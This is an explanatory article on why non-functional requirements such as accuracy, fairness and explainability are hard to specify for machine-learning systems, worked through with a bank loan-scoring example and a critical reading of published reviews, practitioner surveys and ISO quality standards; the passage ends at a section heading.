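# Challenges in meeting non-functional requirements when developing machine-learning-enabled systems

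## Non-functional requirements and what machine learning changes

A non-functional requirement (NFR) specifies how well a software system must work, while a functional requirement specifies what it must do. For a payroll program, "Each month, subtract tax and pension contributions from every employee's gross pay and issue a payslip" is a functional requirement. "Finish the monthly run for 5,000 employees within ten minutes" is non-functional, because a program that took two days would still do the task, but too slowly. Engineers use the term "quality attribute" for the property that an NFR constrains, such as speed, security or ease of maintenance.

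Researchers have worked on NFRs for more than forty years and still define them differently. *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning* (Habibullah and Horkoff, 2021) uses the requirements researcher Martin Glinz's definition, "an attribute of or a constraint on a system". *Classification and Challenges of Non-Functional Requirements in ML-Enabled Systems* (De Martino and Palomba, 2025), a review of the research literature, defines an NFR more narrowly as a criterion for judging how a system operates, rather than any specific behaviour.

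Machine learning (ML) builds part of a program from data instead of from hand-written instructions. Lenders use it to help decide on loans, and hospitals use it to look for cancer. Developers find NFRs for such software harder to state, build in, test and maintain than those for a payroll program. Most of the difficulty arises because the learned part's behaviour depends on data, and because people usually cannot tell from inspecting that part why it gives the answers it does.

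### How a learned component works

A bank, for example, might want to predict which loan applicants are unlikely to repay. Its training data are records of 50,000 past loans, each listing the applicant's income, debts and type of job, and whether the loan was repaid. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program feeds past applicants' details into the formula, compares each resulting score with what happened, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developers stop training and keep the parameters unchanged. The finished model takes a new applicant's details and returns a prediction, here a score between 0 and 1. The bank picks a threshold, and the system flags everyone who scores above it as unlikely to repay. A loan officer then makes the decision.

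Developers cannot judge a model by the loans it was trained on, because it may have memorised them. *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026), a teaching text for professional software testers, describes the usual remedy of splitting the records into three sets. Developers use the training set to adjust the model's parameters and the validation set to compare and tune candidate models. They do not use the test set until the end. It has to be separate from the validation set because developers keep whichever candidate did best on the validation records, and some of that success will be luck.

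The model is only one part of what the bank builds. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2026) defines an ML-enabled system as software that relies on one or more ML components to provide capabilities it needs. In the bank's case, data acquisition code fetches records from its own archive and from a credit bureau. A training pipeline cleans them and produces the model. Interfacing code turns an application form into the numbers the model takes as input, and turns the model's score into a flag. The rest is ordinary code: the web form, the customer database and the loan officer's screen. Lewis and colleagues also want a monitoring component that raises an alert when measurements taken in operation cross a set limit.

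The code surrounding the model also affects the system's quality. If the officer waits eight seconds for a flag, the model may have taken only a few milliseconds and the database the rest. An NFR can therefore apply to the data, the model or the whole system. In *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff (2022) call choosing which one an unsolved problem.

### The bank's requirements, and how to count errors

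The bank sets three NFRs. For accuracy, the system must flag at least 60% of the applicants who would default, and no more than 10% of those who would repay. For fairness, among applicants who would repay, the share flagged must not differ between men and women by more than two percentage points. Men and women are protected groups here, meaning groups whose members share an attribute on which decisions should not discriminate. For explainability, the system must show the loan officer the main reasons for each flag, in words the officer can pass on to the applicant.

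The accuracy requirement is hard to check if a bank refuses everyone it flags, because it never learns which of them would have repaid. Suppose that, as a trial, the bank lends to 1,000 applicants regardless of the flags and waits until the loan terms end.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

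Four rates come out of this table:

- The base rate is the share of applicants who really default: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- The true positive rate is the share of defaulters whom the model flags: 60 of 100, or 60%. Testers also call it recall.
- The false positive rate is the share of good payers whom the model wrongly flags: 90 of 900, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged applicants who really default: 60 of 150, or 40%.

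The model just meets the accuracy requirement, but most of the people it flags would have repaid. Good payers outnumber defaulters nine to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many wrong flags. Precision also depends on the base rate. In a better year, with a base rate of 5% and the same two error rates, the model would flag 30 defaulters and 95 good payers, and precision would drop to 24% although the model had not changed.

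"Accuracy" also has a strict sense, the share of all predictions that are right, which here is 870 of 1,000, or 87%. A program that never flagged anybody would score 90%, so a bank that asked for "90% accuracy" could get a useless system that met its requirement. This is why the requirement above uses two error rates instead. The bank can lower one rate while raising the other by moving the threshold. A lower threshold catches more defaulters but also flags more good payers.

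### Data dependence

In ordinary software engineering, developers assume that a program's behaviour follows from a written specification. A payroll specification, for example, might set the pension contribution at 5% of gross pay. Anyone can use the specification to work out an employee's correct payslip before the program is written, and two competent teams will write programs that calculate the same amounts.

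The loan model breaks this assumption through data dependence. Its training data determine its behaviour, and the data it receives in use determine how good that behaviour is. The bank's specification limits error rates but does not define whether a self-employed plumber with two credit cards should be flagged. If two teams use the same specification and training code, but one trains on loans from a boom and the other on loans from a recession, their models will disagree about the plumber, though both may still pass on their own test sets.

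According to Dussa-Zieger and colleagues, requirements for many AI systems begin as vague goals and the training data implicitly supply the rest, so developers may be unable to trace a requirement to its implementation. They are writing about safety-related systems, but the same applies to the bank. If its officers seldom lent to self-employed people in the past, the archive holds few such loans. The model's treatment of every future self-employed applicant then depends on those few loans, even though nobody at the bank decided that it should.

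### Opacity

The other assumption is that an engineer can trace a fault to a line of code. If a payslip shows the wrong deduction, for example, the engineer can follow the calculation to a line that still holds last year's tax threshold and correct it. The correction does not change payslips that do not use that line.

Suppose the loan model flags a nurse with a steady income and no debts, and she then repays every instalment. The code that multiplies and adds the parameters ran as intended, so it has no faulty line to correct. The flag resulted from thousands of parameters acting together, and none of them stands for "nurse" or for anything else a person could name. A model is opaque when its parameters do not show a person why it gives an output. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues point out that the deep learning models behind much current AI can have billions of parameters.

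A developer may suspect that the archive has too few records of nurses on short contracts, add more and retrain the model. But retraining can change every parameter, and the new model will flag some applicants whom the old one classified correctly. The nurse's case may not have been a fault at all, since the requirement allows the system to flag up to 10% of good payers and she may fall within that allowance. Unlike a wrong payslip, which is a bug, a single wrong flag shows almost nothing about whether the system meets its requirement.

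Data dependence and opacity often occur together, but a system can have one without the other. For example, the bank could use the same 50,000 loans to train a small decision tree, which is a short chain of yes-or-no questions about income and debts. The tree would not be opaque, because an officer could trace the nurse's path through it, but its behavior would still depend entirely on the loan data.

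A system like the bank's will almost always give the same output for the same input, although many descriptions of AI suggest otherwise. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, writes that AI systems do not always produce the same outputs for the same inputs, and Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff call ML systems non-deterministic. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues separate adaptive systems, which keep changing after release, from locked ones, whose parameters stay fixed until somebody retrains them. Locked systems like the bank's are largely deterministic, although rounding and hardware differences can cause variation in large neural networks. If the nurse's application were submitted twice, she would almost certainly get the same flag both times, but no one could have derived that flag from the specification beforehand.

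### New, altered and unchanged attributes

Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff warn that much of what engineers know about NFRs may no longer apply once a system contains ML. How much still applies depends on the attribute. In their review, De Martino and Palomba sort 31 attributes by whether their meaning is new, altered or the same as in ordinary software.

Retrainability is the clearest example of a new non-functional requirement. They define it as the degree to which developers can train a model again on new data without a significant loss of performance. The requirement doesn't apply to a payroll program, which has no model to retrain.

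They also count fairness as new, which is more doubtful. Habibullah and Horkoff describe it as an attribute that has become more prominent, and Habibullah (2025), in *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning Systems*, also lists it among the known attributes that may gain importance. That description seems better. A credit rule that a clerk wrote by hand in 1975 could also discriminate against women, but someone could find the offending clause by reading the rule. A learned model can pick up bias from its training data without anyone writing it down, so developers have to measure for it. ML has made this measurement a routine part of building software, although the concern about fairness is older.

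Machine learning changes what robustness means. De Martino and Palomba define it as a model's ability to maintain performance under uncertainty or deliberate attack. A payroll program is robust if a blank field does not crash it. The loan model can accept the blank field without crashing and still return a confident score that is wrong. Reusability changes in a similar way. A payroll module still adds correctly when another company installs it, provided the rules are the same. If the bank moves its model to a subsidiary that finances cars, the code will run, but there is no guarantee that the error rates will stay the same, since car buyers may default for different reasons than the borrowers in the archive.

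De Martino and Palomba leave the meaning of only a few attributes unchanged, including performance (speed and throughput) and traceability (the ability to follow work items through development). Traceability is still harder to achieve in ML systems, because requirements are difficult to trace into training data. Habibullah suggests that modularity, the division of software into separable parts, may become irrelevant in an ML context. In *Construction of a quality model for machine learning systems*, Siebert, Joeckel and colleagues (2021) accept both reinterpreting old qualities and adding new ones, provided that engineers specify what each quality belongs to, such as the completeness of the training data or the correctness of the trained model.

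### Is accuracy functional or non-functional?

There is no agreement on whether accuracy is a functional or a non-functional requirement. On one view it is clearly functional, because the bank buys the system to tell defaulters from good payers, and a model that cannot do this fails at its task. Testers' terminology follows this view. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues call accuracy, precision and recall "ML functional performance metrics" and reserve "non-functional tests" for matters such as how long a prediction takes.

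De Martino and Palomba count accuracy as an NFR and give it a class of its own. One of their two reasons is that several earlier papers also count it as an NFR. This reason is weak, and their selection of papers makes it weaker, because they screened out papers that treat accuracy solely as a functional goal, of which they report there are many. One rejected paper, for example, was about sorting database questions from a programmers' forum as accurately as possible, and didn't relate accuracy to any other quality of a system. The remaining papers therefore cannot show how researchers in general use the word.

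Their other reason is stronger. Accuracy measures how well a system performs its function, not which function it offers, so it fits their definition of an NFR. The loan example supports this. The function is to return a flag or no flag for each applicant, and a model that flagged people at random would fulfil it. The model's value depends entirely on how often its flags are right. The question hardly arises for payroll, because only complete correctness is acceptable and any error is treated as a bug.

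Lewis and colleagues agree, though their position is somewhat strained. They define a quality attribute as a property beyond a component's basic function, yet they include "functional correctness" in their list of attributes. The definition and the list are consistent only if the basic function is to produce some prediction, good or bad.

A team that classes accuracy as a functional requirement will tend to treat it as fixed and fit fairness, speed and explainability around it. If the team classes it as an NFR, accuracy is one quality among several, and the bank can ask how many missed defaulters it would accept in return for flags that its officers can explain. This second view is more useful for a component that is never entirely right.

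### The ISO quality models

Engineers who want a checklist of quality attributes mostly turn to ISO/IEC 25010, which ISO publishes jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The current version, from 2023, divides product quality into nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability (formerly usability), reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility (formerly portability) and safety. Each has sub-characteristics, and functional correctness is one of those under functional suitability. Both sides of the dispute over accuracy can therefore cite the standard, because it lists correctness as a quality and labels it functional.

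ISO/IEC 25059 extends this model to AI systems. The first edition came out in June 2023 and added five sub-characteristics. The draft second edition, which CEN, the European standards committee, circulated as *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), keeps these and adds environmental sustainability.

| Added sub-characteristic | Characteristic it belongs to | Meaning | In the loan system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional adaptability | Functional suitability | The system takes up information from data or past actions and uses it in later predictions | The model takes account of last year's defaults |
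| User controllability | Interaction capability | A user can intervene in good time | The officer can overrule a flag before a refusal goes out |
| Transparency | Interaction capability | The people concerned receive appropriate information about the system | The officer knows which loans served as training data |
| Robustness | Reliability | The system keeps its level of correctness under any circumstances | Error rates hold when applicants leave fields blank |
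| Intervenability | Security | An operator can intervene in time to prevent harm | Staff can switch the model off if it starts flagging everyone |
| Environmental sustainability (second edition) | Performance efficiency | Ecosystems last for present and future generations | The bank limits the energy spent on training |

Some of these definitions are hard to use as written. No test could cover the "any circumstances" in the definition of robustness, which Lewis and colleagues define more practically as maintaining correctness under specified faults or conditions. The definition of environmental sustainability describes a state of the natural world, which a developer cannot measure in a loan model. The draft sensibly warns that more functional adaptability is not always better, because a system's earlier choices can make unhelpful outcomes more likely. The bank could have this problem if it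 refuses everyone the model flags and then retrains on the loans it granted, because the new training data will contain no evidence that an old flag was mistaken.

The most telling change is to the existing entry for functional correctness. It is still defined as the degree to which a system provides correct results with the needed precision, but the attached note now states that AI systems, and ML models in particular, "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". According to Dussa-Zieger and colleagues, testers therefore need to count the wrong results as well as the right ones, and agree in advance on how many wrong ones are acceptable. Their example is a recall of 90% for a system that predicts defects. The bank's limits of 60% and 10% are a requirement of the same type.

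The bank's other two NFRs fit less well. The draft does not list fairness or explainability as a sub-characteristic of product quality. It mentions both, alongside labour practices, in a note to "societal and ethical risk mitigation", which is part of a separate model for quality in use. The product model has no entry for retrainability. Lewis and colleagues, who give fairness and retrainability their own entries, also object that the 2023 edition mixes attributes of whole systems with attributes of ML components. The draft still lists co-existence, a product's ability to share an environment with other products without harming them, which Lewis and colleagues single out because a model's developer cannot test it alone.

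The second edition is still a draft. National standards bodies voted on it between 18 December 2025 and 12 March 2026, and ISO's page lists the vote as closed and the edition as under development. The *ISO/IEC 25059* page in the quality-standards guide from arc42, a software-architecture project, already refers to a final draft, the stage before publication. CEN expects to publish its European version in July 2027. The first edition remains current until the second is published, though ISO (2023) marks it for revision. The European edition, ISO/IEC (2024), has the same text as the first.

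## What practitioners and research reviews report

In a 2019 position paper, Jennifer Horkoff, a requirements researcher in Gothenburg, argued that some of what engineers know about NFRs might not apply to machine learning, that qualities might conflict in new ways, and that nobody had yet collected the NFRs relevant to ML in one place. The same year, Andreas Vogelsang and Markus Borg wrote that requirements should cover the data as well as the whole system. According to Habibullah's summary, they also held that people who write requirements need to understand ML performance measures, such as the true positive rate in the bank's accuracy requirement.

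A position paper can make a difficulty plausible without showing how common it is. Most of the later evidence comes from De Martino and Palomba's review of 130 studies and from Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff's interviews and survey of practitioners.

### Selecting the 130 studies

De Martino and Palomba began with a database search for papers that mention both machine learning and non-functional requirements, but only 11 of the 3,054 results passed all their checks. The search missed relevant work because a paper on a specific requirement, such as fairness in loan decisions, may never use the term "non-functional requirement". So they also scanned the nearly 57,000 papers that 22 leading conferences and journals had published since 2012, and followed citations to and from the papers they kept. Altogether they screened 94,045 papers and accepted 130, about 70% of which were published from 2021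 to 2023.

They estimate that they spent roughly 1,250 hours on the work. Even if all of that time went to screening, it comes to less than a minute per paper, so they must have rejected most papers on little more than a title and an abstract. The first author did most of the screening alone. As a check, both authors judged the same 100 papers and agreed on 87% of them, then discussed their differences and agreed fully on another 50. These results are weaker support than they appear, because the test papers came from the original database search, where fewer than one paper in a hundred was worth keeping, and two people who reject nearly everything will agree most of the time.

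The choice of venues matters more. Fifteen of the 22 publish mainly software engineering research, and seven publish AI research. The AI venues yielded six candidate papers, and two passed the quality check. De Martino and Palomba take this as a sign that AI researchers seldom write about NFRs. But papers had to be explicitly linked to NFRs to be selected, so it may only show that AI researchers seldom use the language of requirements. The counts below therefore describe what software engineering researchers study, not everything known about fairness or robustness.

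The review reports 31 attributes in six classes, but its list of study counts has 33 entries and its list of definitions has 29. The four extra entries in the first list (efficiency, maintainability, sustainability and usability) are also names of classes. An earlier version of the review had 30 attributes and 23 challenges, and Habibullah still cites those numbers.

### The 26 challenges and their causes

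The reviewers recorded each difficulty that a study tied to a particular non-functional requirement, along with its cause, and merged similar difficulties into 26 challenges. They use "resiliency" to cover security, robustness and privacy. They include fairness under "sustainability" because they count social equality as a form of sustainability.

| Class | Challenges | Causes named |
|---|---|---|
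| Efficiency (3) | Slow responses; memory use; predicting speed and power use on a given device | Design choices made for accuracy; large neural networks; varied hardware without common benchmarks |
| Maintainability (2) | Reproducing a model; reusing or replacing part of one | Randomness in training and hardware; difficulty in finding which part of a network does what |
| Resiliency (6) | Resisting attacks; countering altered inputs; checking models trained elsewhere; preventing theft; simulating use after release; protecting privacy | Exploitable weaknesses in models and training; unsuitable data or malicious code in acquired models; varied real-world conditions; the need to learn from private data |
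| Sustainability (6) | Discrimination; accountability; measuring fairness; better benchmark datasets; energy cost; practitioners' awareness | Biased data, designs and uses; opaque models and thin documentation; unrepresentative datasets; model size; tools that hide environmental cost |
| Usability (1) | Making outputs understandable to users and regulators | Lack of interpretability |
| Cross-cutting (8) | Internal errors; diagnosing behaviour; identifying trade-offs; settling them; combining several models; practitioners' knowledge; tools for assessing NFRs; tools that work on more kinds of model | Wrong parameters and labels; conflicting goals; rules and expectations that vary by domain; unpredictable interactions between models; low awareness; missing metrics |

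Accuracy is the sixth class of attributes, but it has no row because the authors hold that all 26 challenges affect it.

Many of the causes are forms of data dependence or opacity. Data dependence includes biased training data, unrepresentative benchmarks, and the gap between a model's behaviour in development and in use. Opacity makes it hard for developers to diagnose a model or replace one part of it. For example, if a large neural network handled the bank's self-employed applicants badly, there might be no single part responsible that the developers could replace.

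Other challenges have different causes. Slow responses and high memory and energy use come mainly from the size of neural networks. A small decision tree trained on the same loans would have almost none of these problems. Developers' low awareness of non-functional requirements comes from their own training and habits.

Some of the stated causes explain more than others. The stated cause of poor benchmark datasets is "the prevalence of low-quality datasets", which repeats the problem. The reason given for the difficulty of balancing NFRs, that the objectives often conflict, does much the same. The entry on reproducing models is more informative because it lists randomness in the training algorithms and in graphics processors, both of which a developer could investigate.

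The number of studies supporting each challenge also varies. Only one study supports the difficulty of reproducing a model, and two support privacy. The best-supported challenge, setting priorities among competing NFRs, appears in 12 of the 130 studies. Each entry ends with suggestions about which researchers should work on the challenge. The catalogue is best read as a list of what researchers think needs attention, since it doesn't measure how often software projects run into these problems.

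### Where researchers put their attention

Accuracy appears in 104 (80%) of the 130 studies, robustness in 65, fairness in 34, security in 33 and explainability in 15. Maintainability as such appears in two, and traceability in one.

Part of this unevenness comes from naming. De Martino and Palomba count interpretability (20 studies) and transparency (8) separately from explainability, although all three concern whether people can understand a model. In their reference lists, 27 different studies deal with at least one of the three, nearly as many as deal with fairness.

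Another part comes from the kind of ML that researchers tend to study. Computer vision, in which models interpret images or video, accounts for 77 of the studies, decision-making for 31 and language processing for 20. The focus on vision probably raises the count for robustness, because much research on deliberate attacks tests whether slightly altering an image changes a model's answer. Such work is less useful to a bank assessing loan applications, which does not base its decisions on images.

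The bank would also find little research from its own industry. The review's breakdown by domain has one finance entry each for accuracy, robustness, security and interpretability, but none for fairness or explainability, which are two of the bank's three requirements. Most of the fairness studies are not tied to any domain, though, and some of them may well use loan data.

Other reviewers rank the qualities differently. According to Habibullah, a mapping study by Martínez-Fernández and colleagues found that safety and dependability were the most studied properties of AI-based systems. In De Martino and Palomba's set, safety appears in only 14 studies and reliability in 15. The ranking depends heavily on which papers the reviewers included and how they labelled them.

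De Martino and Palomba warn against reading their counts as a measure of importance. A topic may attract papers because it is fashionable, easy to work on, or supported by available data. Accuracy has all three advantages, and it can be measured on any labelled dataset. Usability, by contrast, has only one challenge in their catalogue, and they call for urgent research on it.

### What practitioners said

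Between December 2020 and February 2021, Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff held online interviews of about half an hour with ten people who worked with ML in fields such as medicine, email, security and vehicles. They recruited them through colleagues, industry events and earlier interviewees, and six of the ten worked in Sweden. Habibullah and Horkoff first reported the interviews in the 2021 paper *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning*. The team then turned the difficulties interviewees raised into statements for an online survey, which ran from September 2021 to April 2022. Forty-two people answered at least part of it, and the researchers analysed 30 responses.

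All ten interviewees described difficulties with NFRs, and four recur:

- Uncertainty, meaning that developers cannot guarantee consistent behaviour. One interviewee thought this was why companies fear ML in safety-related products, where they can check a traditional system properly.
- Domain dependence, meaning that the right requirement varies with the product. The bank can live with wrongly flagging 10% of good payers, but that limit says nothing about what a cancer-screening system should achieve.
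- Missing baselines, or the lack of accepted values to compare a measurement with. If officers understand 70% of the reasons that the loan system shows them, nobody can tell the bank whether that is good.
- Costly testing. Interviewees described tests of ML systems as complex, expensive and slow.

Most survey respondents agreed that uncertainty, domain dependence and rigorous testing are challenges, and very few disagreed. Twenty of 26 respondents (77%) agreed that customers' lack of awareness of NFRs is a challenge, and two disagreed. Sixteen (62%) agreed that engineers' lack of awareness is a challenge, and four disagreed. One respondent complained that engineers "care for function (unluckily) not for quality".

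These percentages are imprecise because the sample is small. The gap between 77% and 62% is four people. Even with a random sample of 26 ML practitioners, the true share worried about customers could plausibly be from about 58% to 89%, and the share worried about engineers from about 43% to 78%. The sample was also not random, since the researchers recruited people by email and through social media groups. Half worked in Sweden, only 10 of the 30 placed themselves wholly in industry, and 14 gave their role as researcher. People who answer a survey about NFRs are also likely to care about NFRs, and so to notice when others do not.

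The wording probably also raised agreement, because people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements. Respondents said how far they agreed with statements such as "Lack of awareness among customers about NFRs for ML-enabled systems is a challenge." Agreement with this statement does not show how large the challenge is or whether it ever harmed a project. It also reflects only respondents' opinions about customers, since the researchers did not survey any customers to find out what they knew.

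Of the 29 respondents who said how often they had trouble defining NFRs for ML systems, seven said never, 12 said in fewer than half of their projects, and ten said in half or more. So the difficulties are common but not constant, at least among people interested enough to respond. Some practitioners may also have had such problems without calling them NFR problems. Several interviewees did not know the term, and the researchers had to show them an older list of software qualities before they could discuss it. Eight of the ten interviewees, when asked about NFRs, also brought up general ML problems such as choosing and cleaning training data.

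De Martino and Palomba report similar findings. The causes in their catalogue include the dependence of NFRs on the application domain and a lack of awareness among both customers and engineers. However, their review includes the practitioner study, and they describe their catalogue as extending its findings, so the agreement on awareness probably comes from the same ten interviews and 30 responses rather than from independent evidence.

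A 2021 review by Villamizar and colleagues provides better corroboration. It covered 35 papers published by the end of 2020, months before Habibullah and Horkoff first reported the interviews. According to De Martino and Palomba, Villamizar and colleagues named three main challenges: a lack of knowledge about NFRs, a lack of validation techniques, and handling customers' expectations. These match the interviewees' complaints about awareness and testing fairly well. Habibullah's later group interviews with 19 people at five car companies add detail, but only for one industry.

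### Research volume and practical importance

Survey respondents also rated how important each of 25 attributes is for ML systems. In a 2022 paper with the same main title as the first interview report, *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, the same three researchers estimated how much research exists on each attribute. They searched Scopus, a large database of academic papers, for the attribute's name together with terms such as "machine learning". For attributes with fewer results, they also read a sample of 50 or 100 titles and abstracts and used the share that was relevant to estimate the total number of relevant papers. For fairness, 45 of the 50 sampled papers were relevant, so they estimated that 980 of the 1,089 search results were relevant.

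| Attribute | Scopus results to September 2021 | Estimated relevant papers | Studies in the 130-paper review | Survey respondents' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92,669 | No estimate | 104 | Among the highest |
| Reliability | 5,620 | No estimate | 15 | Among the highest |
| Integrity | 1,015 | No estimate | Not listed | Among the highest |
| Fairness | 1,089 | 980 | 34 | Mostly medium to medium-high |
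| Explainability | 706 | 621 | 15 | Three people chose "not important" |
| Maintainability | 277 | 42 | 2 | Medium or higher from everyone |
| Retrainability | 0 | 0 | 12 | Nobody chose "not important" |

Researchers and practitioners agree about accuracy but differ on other attributes. Respondents rated integrity (data being genuine and safe from unauthorised changes) among the most important attributes, yet it is missing from De Martino and Palomba's list. Every respondent gave maintainability at least a medium rating, but only an estimated 42 papers deal with it. Far more research addresses fairness, although few respondents called it very important.

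The ratings average over products that have little in common, so they do not show that fairness research is unimportant. Email software and industrial sensors may rarely be used to make decisions about people, but a bank's system can be unlawful if it is unfair. The interviewees also said that the importance of a requirement depends on the domain. The ratings do not include the views of the bank's applicants, who might rate fairness and explainability differently from the people who build the system.

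The figures for research volume can also mislead. Almost any ML paper reports its accuracy, so most of the 92,669 results for "accuracy" probably just contain the word, and the researchers did not screen a sample to check. When they screened 100 papers for maintainability, only 15 were relevant, because many of the others used ML to predict how maintainable other software would be. The screening also depended on judgement. The three researchers' independent decisions agreed only modestly better than chance on explainability (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement) and slightly worse than chance on ethics. They resolved their differences through discussion, but another team might have reached different decisions.

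### Why one search found nothing on retrainability

The last row of the table seems contradictory because three researchers found no papers on retrainability, while two others later listed 12. One interviewee had named retrainability as a new requirement that ML brings, which raises the questions of when to retrain, how, and on which data.

Wording is the most likely explanation. The Scopus search matched the literal word "retrainability", which hardly anyone uses, and the researchers suspected that papers used other names for the idea. De Martino and Palomba instead read each paper before assigning it to an attribute, even if the paper used different words. For example, they filed a paper about "memory problems" and "battery drain" under energy consumption. They could likewise count a paper about updating a model with new data as a study of retrainability.

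Dates may explain some of the difference, since the Scopus search stopped in September 2021 and the review runs to 2023. But a later search for the same rare word would probably still have missed most of the 12. The count of zero reflects differences in vocabulary, which casts some doubt on the other low counts in the table, such as the 77 results for testability. The researchers were surprised by that number too, and offered the same explanation.

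### Systems built on language models

Hardly any of this evidence concerns large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text. Developers usually get these models from another company and steer them with written instructions. De Martino and Palomba deliberately exclude LLMs, expecting them to bring distinct problems such as hallucination, where a model produces fluent but false statements. The practitioner survey closed in April 2022, seven months before the release of ChatGPT.

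Habibullah argues that older forms of ML remain essential in areas such as driving and medical devices, and that much of the work on NFRs will potentially apply to generative AI as well. The first claim is sound, and the bank's loan model is an example. The second is truer of some findings than others. Suppose the bank also buys access to an LLM to draft its refusal letters. Its managers may be just as unaware of NFRs as the customers in the survey, and they will still lack a baseline for a good explanation. But the interviewees' troubles with selecting training data and deciding when to retrain apply to developers who have the data and control the training. Here the supplier mostly makes those decisions, and the bank has to write requirements for a component whose training data it has never seen.

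## Why quality requirements are hard to write for a learned component

A requirement usually starts as a general goal, such as a bank manager's wish to stop lending to people who won't repay. To make the goal testable, an analyst chooses a measure, sets a level, decides which part of the system the requirement applies to, and divides it into smaller requirements for the people who build each part. These steps take skill on a payroll project, but engineers know how to do them. With a learned component, each step can fail, mostly because the component's behavior depends on data and its inner workings are opaque.

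### The achievable level is unknown before training

The bank requires its system to flag at least 60% of defaulters and at most 10% of good payers. Nobody could know when writing these numbers whether any model would reach them, because that depends on how well the information on an application form predicts default. Some borrowers stop paying because they fall ill or divorce two years later, which the form cannot record. An engineer who promises that a payroll run will take ten minutes can estimate the time from the number of employees, and buy a faster computer if the estimate is wrong. The bank has to train models and measure them to find out whether its targets are achievable. Even then, a poor result does not show whether a better model exists or the data contain too little information.

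If the best model catches only 45% of defaulters, the bank can collect more data, cancel the project or lower the requirement to 45%. Lowering it is cheapest, but a requirement that the bank sets after seeing the result only describes what its team has built.

The level that a customer needs can be just as unclear. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people at five companies in the Swedish car industry who worked on perception systems, which use ML to recognise pedestrians, vehicles and lanes. One wondered whether a model would be good enough if it found every object but half its detections were false alarms. Two said that clients sometimes ask for the impossible. A client sends a well-written specification and then the data, and the supplier discovers that "given this data, these requirements are basically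 impossible to meet".

### A project whose requirements emerged late

Brazil's federal government runs a website where citizens propose policies, and by March 2026 it had collected more than 60,000 proposals. Officials could not read them all, so a team began using ML to sort them by theme. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) traced this project's requirements over 15 months. No single document listed them, so the researchers worked through 43 records, including task descriptions, code, presentations and meeting notes, and interviewed six people involved. They counted any condition for accepting, integrating or using the system as a requirement, even if nobody had recorded it as one.

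| Kind | Number found | Stated in a task description or meeting note |
|---|---|---|
| Functional requirements | 21 | 13 |
| Non-functional requirements | 12 | 6 |
| Acceptance criteria | 23 | 13 |
| Evaluation criteria | 22 | 6 |
| Success criteria | 17 | 0 |
| Total | 95 | 38 |

The team had formalised only 40% of the 95 items, even though a mention in a meeting note counted as formalising. The interviews brought up another 21 items missing from the records, which would lower the share to about a third. The team had formalised none of the success criteria, which state what would make the project worthwhile.

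The most important missing requirement was the list of themes. The team first let an algorithm group similar proposals, but realised that managers would struggle to understand the resulting topics. A dictionary of categories then passed between several people before someone on the business side rejected it as "not at all what I want". The team eventually adapted a vocabulary that federal agencies already used. The director of the body that had requested the website called this vocabulary merely the best available at the time, and complained that it used the administration's language rather than the citizens'. "Accuracy" had no definite meaning until the team chose a vocabulary, because that choice determined which answers counted as correct.

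The participants never agreed on how accurate the system had to be. One hoped that the model would sort most proposals correctly, but admitted that the team had never set a numerical target. Another noticed that stakeholders learned nothing from the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a single number. Experts who looked at a sample of sorted proposals judged the results "still very far off", but did not say what figure would satisfy them.

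Other requirements appeared only when the team tried to connect the model to the rest of the system. The developers had run it on graphics processors in their laboratory, but the production servers had none. The product team had also expected three categories with a score for each, but received one category with three scores. The researchers found no evidence that the classifier went into production or that anyone evaluated how useful it was to its intended users.

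Ferreira and colleagues conclude that most of the requirements emerged from experiments, model outputs and integration. Their dates support this only loosely, since 36 of the 95 items first appear in the opening phase, though the team was already experimenting with models by then. The lead author was also an engineer on the team, conducted all the interviews and did most of the analysis. Some of the trouble had little to do with ML. The work was outside the agreed plan and no senior official pushed for it, and vague requests and absent sponsors harm ordinary software projects too. A problem more specific to ML was that people could not judge a set of categories until a model had produced some results with it.

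### One fairness requirement at three scopes

An analyst who has a measure and a required level must still decide what they apply to. Habibullah reports that 72% of respondents to the practitioner survey defined NFRs over the whole system, 17% over the model and 11% over the data. With only 30 responses analysed, 11% is at most three people. The ten interviewees, however, slightly favoured measuring NFRs on the model. A team that followed both habits would set a requirement for the whole system but test only the model.

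The bank's fairness requirement shows why this matters, even if everyone accepts its definition of fairness, which is itself disputed.

| Scope | What the requirement becomes |
|---|---|
| Data | The archive records default as accurately for women as for men, and holds enough loans to both |
| Model | Among applicants who would repay, the shares of men and women flagged differ by at most two percentage points |
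| Whole system | Among applicants who would repay, the shares of men and women refused differ by at most two percentage points |

Suppose the model wrongly flags 10% of the men who would repay and 11% of the women, which meets the requirement. Loan officers make the final decision, and if they overrule half of the wrong flags for men but only a fifth of those for women, the bank refuses 5% of the men who would repay and 8.8% of the women. The system then fails the requirement by a wide margin. The data version of the requirement cannot replace either of the others, because an archive contains no flags or error rates, and a bank could balance its records perfectly and still train a model that treats the two groups differently.

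Some qualities apply only to certain parts of an ML system. Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff could define usability for a model, its results and the whole system, but not for training data, because it is unclear what learning to use data would mean for a user. Habibullah later divided ML systems into finer components, much like those of the bank's system, so that analysts can write clearer requirements by naming the component each one applies to. However, the components still affect one another. In the survey, 22 of 26 respondents agreed that measuring one NFR can depend on another NFR that applies to a different part of the system.

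### From system goals to data requirements

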